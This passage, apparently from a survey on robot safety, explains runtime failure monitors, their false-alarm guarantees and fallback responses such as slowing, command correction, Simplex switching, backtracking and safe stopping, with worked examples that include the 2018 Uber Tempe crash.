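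A close reading of one model's reasoning showed that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. That bias would make a monitor miss failures. More reasoning did not remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer explanations than right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best model's score from 77.3 to 79.7 per cent. The crop corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, probably because it sometimes removed useful context.

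These were finished attempts. A monitor like Sentinel has to judge attempts still in progress, which is presumably harder because a slow robot and a stuck robot can look alike. Force sensors might help with contact, but the test used only images and text, although four of the sources recorded force or sound.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

The monitors of plans and features produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Examples of failure are hard to collect, so many researchers set the threshold from successful runs alone, using a method called conformal prediction.

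Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. If the robot completes a twentieth run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score of all, so the chance that it is the new one is 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore use the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold, and a new successful run has at most a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. Unlike the thresholds of 6.63 and 10.83 for the residual test, this threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

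The 5 per cent covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks the score. This is easy to see for Sentinel's plan comparison, because its total can only rise, so if the final total is below the threshold, every earlier total was too. For scores that rise and fall, researchers often use a threshold that changes during the run. For instance, a risk score might normally increase while a robot grips an object, and a fixed threshold would have to allow for that increase throughout the run.

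Even under constant conditions, the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and about one set in seven would lead to an actual false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. The number of runs also limits how low a false-alarm rate the engineer can guarantee. With ten runs, as in the chair test, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

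The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. Agia points out that a similar guarantee for the detection rate would also require data from failed runs. A limit for one monitor does not cover a combination, because each extra monitor adds its own false alarms.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that new runs resemble the recorded ones. Agia's box task shows what can happen when they don't. One monitor compared the policy's image features with those from recorded successful runs. With ordinary boxes, it raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of successful runs. With boxes of unusual sizes, the robot still succeeded 41 per cent of the time, but the monitor raised an alarm in every successful run, because the unfamiliar boxes raised all the scores while the threshold stayed the same. The false-alarm rate of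 Sentinel's plan comparison rose only from 6 to 7 per cent. Its score evidently depends less on the box's appearance, although the theory does not guarantee this.

One remedy is to vary the conditions before setting the threshold. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, started with an existing monitor called SAFE, a small network that converts the internal values of a vision-language-action model into a risk score. They recorded extra runs with clutter, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, such as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl" in place of "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl". They added some of these runs to the monitor's training data and others to the data used to set the threshold.

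On a real robot, the monitor's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. F1 is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. More than half of the test runs failed, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73 for the first policy, well above the improved monitor, and 0.77 for the second. The monitor's scores are averages over nominal false-alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent, and few people would use a monitor at the upper end of that range.

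For the first policy, most of the gain came from training. Adding the extra runs only to the threshold data raised F1 to just 0.45. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes nobody thought to include. For example, an engineer who records runs in clutter and poor light has no particular reason to expect the threshold to hold in rain.

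### Forecasting a failure before the action

All these monitors assess the current situation or the current plan. A robot holding a full cup over a table may look fine now, but its next planned movement will knock over a vase. Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, is therefore designed to predict the outcome of the planned action.

The first of the monitor's two networks converts the current camera image into a short list of numbers and then into a risk between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs, so they had to decide how to label the early part of a failed run. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even when the robot was still working normally. A monitor trained this way can raise its alarm much too early or too late.

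Ma and colleagues have people mark the moment when things went wrong, but only in the runs where a preliminary monitor is most uncertain. That monitor learns without human labels, from warning signs such as inconsistent plans, freezing and sudden large movements. Liu and colleagues use a less laborious approximation, in which the target risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run and stays at 0 throughout a successful one.

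ReAP's second network takes the planned actions and the numbers for the current image, and predicts what those numbers will be after the robot carries out the actions. ReAP then applies the first network's risk calculation to the predicted numbers. It raises an alarm if either the present risk or the future risk crosses its threshold, which again comes from successful runs.

Across four combinations of policies and simulated tasks, ReAP averaged a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent. Its advantage over other monitors was mostly speed. For one policy, another monitor, FIPER, had a slightly higher balanced accuracy (81 per cent against 77), but its first alarm came on average 81 per cent of the way through a failed run, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP. Both averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

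To test whether the forecast used the planned actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The forecasting network's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent, so the planned actions did contain useful information. But forecasting added only a little to the network that used the present image. On their main measure, which rewards correct and early alarms, the present-image network scored 0.671 for this policy, the forecasting network 0.683 and the two together 0.701.

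On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 80 per cent for picking up cubes and 90 per cent for stacking plates. The policy took 67 milliseconds to make a plan, and the forecast added 14. The researchers only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so the test does not show whether an early warning would have prevented any of the failures. Unlike Sentinel and VLA-FAIL, ReAP also needs failed runs for training, and collecting them can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

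### A guarantee for continuous checking

Conformal thresholds depend on recorded runs that resemble the new one. Residual tests avoid this dependence, but repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one is almost certain over 400 independent checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no recorded runs to set its threshold and whose guarantee holds at every moment of a run.

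It uses a barrier certificate, a formula that gives each situation a danger score B. For the delivery robot, B might be close to 0 in the middle of the pavement, and it must be at least 1 anywhere off the pavement. The certificate is valid if, from any safe situation, B does not rise on average in the next step. The probability that the robot will ever leave the pavement is then at most the starting value of B, so a robot that starts at 0.02 has at most a 2 per cent chance of leaving it.

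When engineers learn such a formula from data, it may be wrong, or it may stop being valid when a motor weakens. The monitor tests this by making imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with one unit of money, M = 1, and updates it after every step:

new M = M × (1 + λ × (new B − old B))

The stake λ must be chosen before the new B is known, and it can be at most 1 divided by the old B, so that M never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the bets cannot be profitable on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that M ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at M = 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of being falsely triggered during the whole run, no matter how often the monitor checks or when the run stops.

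The simplest rule is to bet the maximum every time. M then equals the current B divided by the starting B, so a robot whose B starts at 0.02 triggers an alarm when B reaches 0.4. But a robot whose B starts at 0.1 triggers one only when B reaches 2, and by then it may have left the pavement. Cao and colleagues' monitor therefore bets more after B has been rising and stops betting after B has been falling, which protects the money already won.

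Both rules were tested on simulated systems, with 1,000 starting points and 1,000 runs from each. With a valid certificate and a 5 per cent limit, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9 per cent under the adjusted rule and 4.8 per cent under the simple one. In two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded the limit for about 80 per cent of starting points under the adjusted rule, compared with 18 and 24 per cent under the simple one.

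The guarantee covers each run separately, so a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could average five false alarms daily. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent for the whole day, the alarm threshold for M would have to rise to 2,000, which would slow detection. An alarm is evidence only that the certificate is no longer valid, and a robot can leave its safe area without triggering one. The monitor also does not detect a robot that stays safely on the pavement but delivers the parcel to the wrong address.

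Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm in three tasks. They introduced faults such as rotating the commanded direction by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, this fell to 19. The arm completed its task in only 12 runs without the stop and 10 with it.

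For this test, the researchers lowered the threshold at the start of each run to get earlier alarms. This weakened the guarantee, raising the limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent, although no fault-free run triggered one. With the standard threshold, which keeps the 10 per cent limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Even with the lower threshold, the monitor missed several faults in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence for an alarm.

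## What can the machine do once an alarm sounds?

When an alarm from Cao and colleagues' monitor stopped a faulty robot arm, the arm left its workspace much less often, but it still completed hardly any of its tasks. Stopping is the most disruptive response to an alarm, and a machine often has milder ones. It can slow down, or change only the dangerous part of a command. If the policy is unreliable, a simpler controller can take over, or the machine can undo its last movements and try again. These responses let the machine do more of its task, but they require more of the machine to be working properly.

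### Slowing down

Industrial arms that work beside people slow down as a matter of routine. Under speed and separation monitoring, an arm must stay far enough from a person to come to rest before the two could touch. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the calculation from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The minimum distance, called the protective separation distance, is a sum of six terms:

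S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. Its control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The worker's approach until the arm is at rest (1.6 m/s for 0.4 s) | 0.64 |
| S_r | The arm's movement before it reacts (1 m/s for 0.1 s) | 0.10 |
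| S_s | The arm's movement while it brakes evenly to a stop | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the sensed area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the worker and the arm | 0.10 |
| S_p | Total | 1.19 |

Systems that do not measure the worker's speed use a fixed value of 1.6 metres per second. More than half of the total distance comes from the worker's movement, so a faster stop reduces it by shortening both the arm's path and the time in which the worker can get closer.

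The same rule can set a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the current distance S to find the highest speed at which the arm may approach a person. If the arm brakes evenly, the limit is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the worker's speed, a is the arm's braking deceleration, T is its reaction time, and C now includes all the allowances for sensing. With the values in the table, the arm may move at 1 metre per second when the worker is 1.19 metres away, at 0.78 metres per second when the worker is 1 metre away, and at 0.5 metres per second when the worker is 0.79 metres away. At 0.46 metres, it must stand still.

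These limits depend heavily on how fast engineers assume the person moves. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 metres per second for a laboratory arm because the workspace was small. The arm needed 0.23 seconds to react and stop, so the allowance for human movement was 18 centimetres. At the standard 1.6 metres per second, it would have been 37 centimetres. The lower speed may be reasonable for a seated person's hand, but it would be too low for someone walking up to the arm.

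Many factories use a simpler arrangement with fixed zones. In the robot cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm moves at its normal speed while both are clear. Once somebody enters the warning field, the arm's speed falls linearly as they approach the protective field and reaches zero at its edge. If the fields begin at 1.2 and 2.2 metres, the arm moves at half speed when a person is at 1.7 metres. At 1.2 metres it stops, although the calculation above would still have permitted full speed. Fixed zones are easier to check, but the robot loses more working time. The paper therefore proposes a slower feedback loop around the fast one, in which cameras record where people stand over time and software uses the record to suggest better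 zones.

Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted to recover working time by adding context. Ordinary distance sensors cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart that brings parts, so a robot arm slows down for both. The arm could let the cart come closer, since a collision with it would only cost money. The team used thermal cameras to tell the two apart and could detect a person up to four metres away, although clothing, helmets and goggles hide much of the body's heat. They also considered a pressure-sensitive floor. They estimated that a worker puts 25 to 60 kilograms on each foot and a cart 50 to 200 kilograms on each wheel, so the ranges overlap and weight alone cannot always distinguish them. An arm that mistakes a worker for a cart will let the worker come too close, so it would be safest to assume a person whenever the sensor is unsure.

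This calculation used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, has fully absorbed that document. The distance formulas are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply them. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed the standard as harmonised, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer who follows it can now presume that a machine meets the legal safety requirements it covers. However, the scope published by ISO (2025) excludes service robots in places open to the public, so the standard would not apply to the delivery robot, although its designers could use the same calculation.

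### Altering the command

A speed limit slows the whole movement, including the parts that lead away from danger. A control barrier function is more selective. Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and d is its current distance. Its safety margin is h = d − 0.5, which is positive as long as the robot is far enough away. The rule is that the margin may not shrink faster than a fixed gain γ times the margin itself:

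rate of change of h ≥ −γh

If the robot drives straight at the wall with speed v, the margin shrinks at the rate v. With a gain of 1 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and at up to 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If it starts from 2 metres away and always drives at the highest permitted speed, its margin falls from 1.5 metres to 0.55 after one second, 0.20 after two and 0.07 after three, but never reaches zero.

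The software that applies this rule sits between the policy and the motors. At every step it finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command. Most of the time the two are identical. But suppose the robot is 0.9 metres from the wall and the policy commands a diagonal movement, at 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.6 along it. The limit towards the wall is 0.4, so the software reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.4 and leaves the speed along it at 0.6. The robot turns more nearly parallel to the wall and continues along the corridor at the same rate.

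The gain, γ, determines how late the robot brakes. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at γ times its speed. At 1.5 metres per second, a gain of 1 requires a gentle deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. A gain of 3 lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it must then brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. If the wheels can manage only 2 on wet concrete, the robot will break the rule and may get too close to the wall. The guarantee therefore holds only if the machine can carry out the corrected command. Engineers have to choose the gain for the most slippery surface or change it when the surface changes.

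A more complete version takes stopping into account from the start. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to separation monitoring. The method predicts how close a person and an arm would get if the arm began a worst-case stop now. Ordinary monitoring assumes that the person keeps moving at a constant speed, which makes the prediction inaccurate and causes unnecessary halts. The method therefore also uses the person's acceleration. The paper compares two versions in simulation and on a real arm. One mainly adjusted the arm's speed and kept it near its planned path, with an average path error 63 per cent lower than that of the other, which made larger evasive movements. Staying near the planned path also makes it easier for people nearby to predict where the arm will go.

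A robot cannot complete a task that conflicts with its barrier function. If the parcel box is 0.3 metres from the wall, the policy will keep commanding the robot forward and the software will keep holding it at 0.5 metres. Two barriers can also conflict. When a person walks up behind a robot that is already close to a wall, there may be no command that satisfies both limits. The margin also depends on an accurate measurement of d, so a glass wall that the sensors do not detect imposes no limit.

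### Switching to a simpler controller

Correcting single commands makes sense when the policy is mostly right. If the policy has become unreliable, another controller can take over. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral dissertation builds on Simplex, summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For the delivery robot, the safe algorithm could be a short program that brakes in a straight line, and the other could be a large trained policy that nobody can fully verify.

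Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A quick check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The user always gets a correct list and usually gets it quickly.

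Nobody can say whether a given steering command is correct, so Sha's solution for a moving machine is to check where the command would lead. If the machine would stay within the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, the system lets the command through, even if it looks odd. If the machine might leave that region, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

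This condition determines when the backup controller must take over. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the edge of a loading dock at 1.5 metres per second, and its backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Braking takes 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres. If the system checks five times a second, the robot can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check, so the backup must take over at least 1.43 metres from the edge. If it took over at 1 metre, the robot would go over the edge at half a metre per second with its brakes fully on, even though the backup was working correctly.

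Context also changes where the system has to switch, so a system that didn't account for the rain would switch too late. If the wet dock halves the available braking, the stopping distance doubles to 2.25 metres, and the system has to switch 2.55 metres from the edge.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. To get the benefit of both, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle. The normal controller therefore may not use its full abilities if they would take the aircraft outside that range.

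Simplex also has to protect the backup. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, that both meet their deadlines, and that the simple controller works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. If they have not allowed for worn brakes, which lengthen the stopping distance, a switching rule based on good brakes will act too late even though all the software is sound. Residual tests like those in the previous section could help by showing that the robot no longer slows down as predicted.

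The system also needs a rule for returning control to the complex policy. If the backup hands over as soon as the robot is just inside the safe region, the policy may immediately drive it out again, and the robot will jerk back and forth between the two controllers. A common remedy is to require a larger safety margin for switching back to the policy than for switching to the backup.

### Recovering and trying again

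A backup that brakes keeps the robot on the dock but does not deliver the parcel. To finish the job, the machine must return to a situation its policy can handle. Giving it more time seldom helps much. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) doubled the time limit for three vision-language-action models on long simulated tasks, and success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

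Landeg and Tambe attribute the robot's drift to the compounding of errors that Ross and colleagues analysed, which can begin when a robot drops or knocks over an object. Their method, Backtrack, tries to reverse part of that drift. A small added network, similar to SAFE in the previous section, estimates the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software pauses the policy, moves the arm back along the path it has just taken, and lets the same policy try again.

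The software stores the movements the arm actually made rather than the ones the policy commanded. If the policy told the arm to move down five centimetres and the table blocked it after two, reversing the command would lift the arm three centimetres too high. The software also reverses the gripper's commands, so if the arm retreats past the moment of a grasp, the gripper opens again.

The retreat can have a fixed length or continue until the estimated probability of failure drops below a second, lower threshold. As with Simplex, the gap between the two thresholds helps prevent repeated switching. The software also waits after each retreat before starting another, and it limits the number of retreats in a run. For the three policies, the researchers chose trigger thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. High thresholds make sense because every retreat takes time and can spoil an attempt that would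 have succeeded.

Backtracking does not undo changes to the scene. If the arm has pushed a cup aside, the cup stays where it is, and the returning arm may push it further. The arm also gets only close to its earlier position, because it follows the reversed movements imperfectly. In the tests, the method still prevented between 19 and 48 per cent of failures on the long tasks. Outside a simulator, a path that was clear a few seconds ago may now be blocked. The delivery robot could not safely reverse down its ramp without checking for the person with the trolley.

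A second attempt can also repeat the first mistake. Backtrack relies on the approximate return, and on any randomness in the policy, to make the new attempt different. Landeg and Tambe mention an earlier method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, which directly steers the policy away from behaviour that has recently failed. It needs demonstrations to learn what progress looks like, whereas Backtrack learns only from the policy's own successful and failed runs.

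Retracing the arm's path is the wrong repair if the camera cannot see the object. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the robot choose between repairs by predicting their results. Before each new stretch of actions, the software prepares up to three options. The robot can carry on with the policy's plan, move its head camera to a better viewpoint and get a new plan from the policy, or locate the object again and use an ordinary motion planner to reach for it. Moving the camera is likely to help most if a box hides the cup, while reaching for the cup's new position may be better if it has slipped.

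For each option, one network predicts the numerical features of the future camera image, and another uses those features to estimate how far the task will have progressed. The robot carries out the option with the greatest estimated progress, or continues with its plan if there is a tie. All predictions refer to the same future moment, because otherwise a slow repair could look better than a fast one by having more time to make progress. To train the networks, Wen and colleagues ran the available options from the same starting point and measured how close each one brought the robot to its goal.

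ReAP, the forecasting monitor in the previous section, predicts whether the planned action is risky, but a high risk does not show that any alternative would be better. ForkCast compares the planned action with alternatives directly, so it does not need an alarm threshold. On simulated tasks in which the researchers hid or displaced the object, it raised the success rate from 13.3 to 30.0 per cent.

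However, this comparison requires the robot to move its camera and look around before every decision, even when it then carries on as planned. The robot also has no option to stop, so if all three predicted futures are bad, it will still take the action with the least bad prediction. A robot near people would therefore need a separate, lower-level safety system.

### Stopping

When none of these responses is good enough, the machine should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that pulls over. Switching off the car's motor on a motorway would not meet this definition, because the car would roll to a halt in traffic.

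On many traditional machines, an emergency stop cuts the power, and the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The robot's safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires power, sensors and working control software.

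Researchers built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid robot's stop function can be certified with existing methods. A small humanoid, the Unitree G1, moved cubes between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m area. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guarded the open side. If anyone broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety-rated controller wirelessly signalled the robot to halt and stand. The robot also had to stand still if it lost the connection, and after a stop it could not restart until a person reset the system.

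Certified parts can handle every step up to sending the signal. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the sensing and decision stages together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. That design then cuts the power with two switches, whose failure rate engineers can also calculate. No such figure exists for the humanoid's balancing software, and its onboard computer is not safety-rated. The certified parts can therefore only send a request to software that may itself have failed.

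Even when the software works, the robot may not always be able to stop. A humanoid with one foot in the air and its weight moving forward may have to finish the step before it can stand. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate, for each moment of a task, the probability that the robot could stop safely if someone pressed the emergency button. A stop is safe if the robot reaches a stable stance with both feet on the ground within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or bending a joint too far.

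The estimates come from simulation, because testing failed stops on a real robot would wreck it. The simulator starts from positions that the robot has passed through, runs the stopping program and records whether it succeeds. A neural network learns from the results. Most positions are easy to stop from and add little to its training, so the method repeatedly picks new ones from the regions where the network's predictions are worst. The most important error to avoid is predicting that the robot can stop when it can't.

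During operation, the robot begins an automatic stop as soon as the estimated probability of success falls below a set level. This is the Simplex condition with a learned boundary instead of a calculated one. If the level is 95 per cent, the robot should begin stopping while its chance of success is still close to 95 per cent. But a shove from a passer-by could reduce the probability from 99 to 60 per cent between two checks, and the robot would then begin stopping too late. The network's estimates also apply only to the task and surroundings it was trained for, so an unfamiliar floor could make them wrong without any sign of trouble.

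For other machines, the difficulty is where to stop. A drone uses battery power to hover, so it needs a landing place within range. The delivery robot can stop almost anywhere without falling over, but halfway across a road it would be safer to continue to the far kerb. A good fallback for such machines therefore needs the same context as normal operation, and may need it just when the sensors have become unreliable. Pulling over is usually sensible for a driverless car, but in San Francisco in 2023 a Cruise car did so after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

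## How do noise, delay and false alarms make a loop go wrong?

A loop with a good monitor and a sensible fallback can still do harm, because it acts on measurements that may be noisy, late or wrong. Noise can make a machine brake for a hazard that isn't there. Delay can make it correct an error it has already corrected. Engineers have remedies for both, but most take time or make the machine less useful, and a remedy for noise often adds delay.

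### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a delivery robot meets a real hazard, such as a child about to run into its path, in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with people. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 real hazards, and the monitor detects 95 of them. The other 99,900 encounters are harmless, but 999 of them trigger an alarm. The robot therefore stops 1,094 times, and only 95 of those stops, about 8.7 per cent, are for real hazards.

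The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of encounters that are hazardous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, harmless encounters are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

A perfect detection rate would hardly help this robot, since it would add only five correct alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If engineers raise the alarm threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, about 100 false alarms remain. But a higher threshold also lowers the detection rate. If that rate falls to 80 per cent, about 44 per cent of the alarms are correct, and the robot misses 20 hazards instead of 5. It avoids 60 needless stops for each extra hazard it misses.

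On a pavement, where a needless stop wastes a few seconds, the lower threshold is clearly better. The choice is harder on a motorway, because a car that brakes sharply for nothing may be hit from behind. A low threshold is easier to justify when the response is milder, such as slowing down, because each false alarm then does less harm. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a car that stopped for every object its laser sensed would spend far less time driving.

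The hazard rate also depends on context. Outside a school at the end of the day, it might be 1 in 20. With the original threshold and the same sensor and software, 83 per cent of the robot's alarms would then be correct. A robot that tracks its location could therefore use a more sensitive threshold near the school than on an empty industrial estate.

Designers of automatic emergency braking for ordinary cars face the same choice. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an in-depth investigation of an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars after drivers complained of sudden braking with no apparent obstruction ahead (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). According to the case summary in *Forward Collision Avoidance*, Honda knew of 412 possibly related reports and replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. AP's *US probe of Hondas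 that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024) describes a larger investigation covering nearly 3 million Hondas and 1,294 complaints.

That is roughly one report for every 700 cars in the first case and one complaint for every 2,300 in the second. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never report a needless stop, and a driver who failed to notice a cyclist might report a correct stop as false. The counts also exclude the collisions that the systems prevented, so they are not enough to judge whether the thresholds are too low. But false braking is common enough for a regulator to treat it as a possible safety defect.

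### Waiting for confirmation

Suppose a car's monitor checks the road ten times a second, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour on average.

Engineers often require several alarms in a row before the machine responds. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a trillion, or about one false response in 3,000 years of continuous driving. But waiting for the third alarm delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres. If braking at 7 metres per second squared from the first alarm would have stopped the car just short of a pedestrian, braking equally hard from the third means it hits them at about 23 kilometres per hour.

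The benefit is usually much smaller than this calculation suggests, because errors are seldom independent. A shadow that resembles a person in one camera image will probably still resemble one a tenth of a second later, and a miscalibrated sensor gives a wrong reading at every check. If 3.6 false readings still begin each hour, but each has a 90 per cent chance of continuing at the next check, then 81 per cent of them last for at least three checks. The car still responds to 2.9 false alarms an hour, despite the added delay.

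Cao and colleagues' betting monitor builds up to an alarm more gradually, because an isolated jump in danger has little lasting effect on its total. Its threshold can also be stricter early in a run than later without weakening the guarantee on false alarms.

Uber's self-driving software had a fixed waiting period in 2018. On 18 March that year, one of the company's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour when its radar first detected her.

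| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
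| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The classifications were noisy, and the design made the noise far more harmful than it needed to be. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. It could not work out a direction from one position, so it treated her as stationary or, once it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, predicted that she would travel along her lane. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, however the software classified her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

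By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could not avoid the pedestrian without braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

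After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour.

The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance, without the wait, would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 kilometres per hour. However, another setting limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so removing the wait alone would have helped less. The discarded positions were probably the more serious fault, since more than four seconds passed between the first detection and the first correct prediction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have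 had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and with ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

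Uber then changed the radar frequency, kept Volvo's system on and made its own software retain an object's earlier positions. It shortened the one-second wait in stages, then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour on a one-mile loop. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash, where they would also be more dangerous.

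### Correcting with an old measurement

Delay can destabilise a loop even when no alarm is involved. Suppose a bump pushes the delivery robot 10 centimetres to the right of its line. At each step, the software measures the offset and steers back by 120 per cent of it, which is slightly too much:

new offset = current offset − 1.2 × measured offset

If each measurement is up to date, the robot overshoots to 2 centimetres left of the line, then to 0.4 centimetres right of it, and soon settles. If every measurement is one step old, the first correction uses the reading from before the bump and does nothing. The second moves the robot back towards the line, but the third is still based on the original 10-centimetre offset and pushes the robot far past the line. The table gives the offset in centimetres, with negative numbers for the left.

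| Step | Fresh measurement | One step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −25.5 |

Each swing is wider than the last, even though every reading was accurate when the sensor took it. With fresh measurements, this loop settles as long as the correction is below 200 per cent. The limit falls to 100 per cent when the measurements are one step old and to about 62 per cent when they are two steps old.

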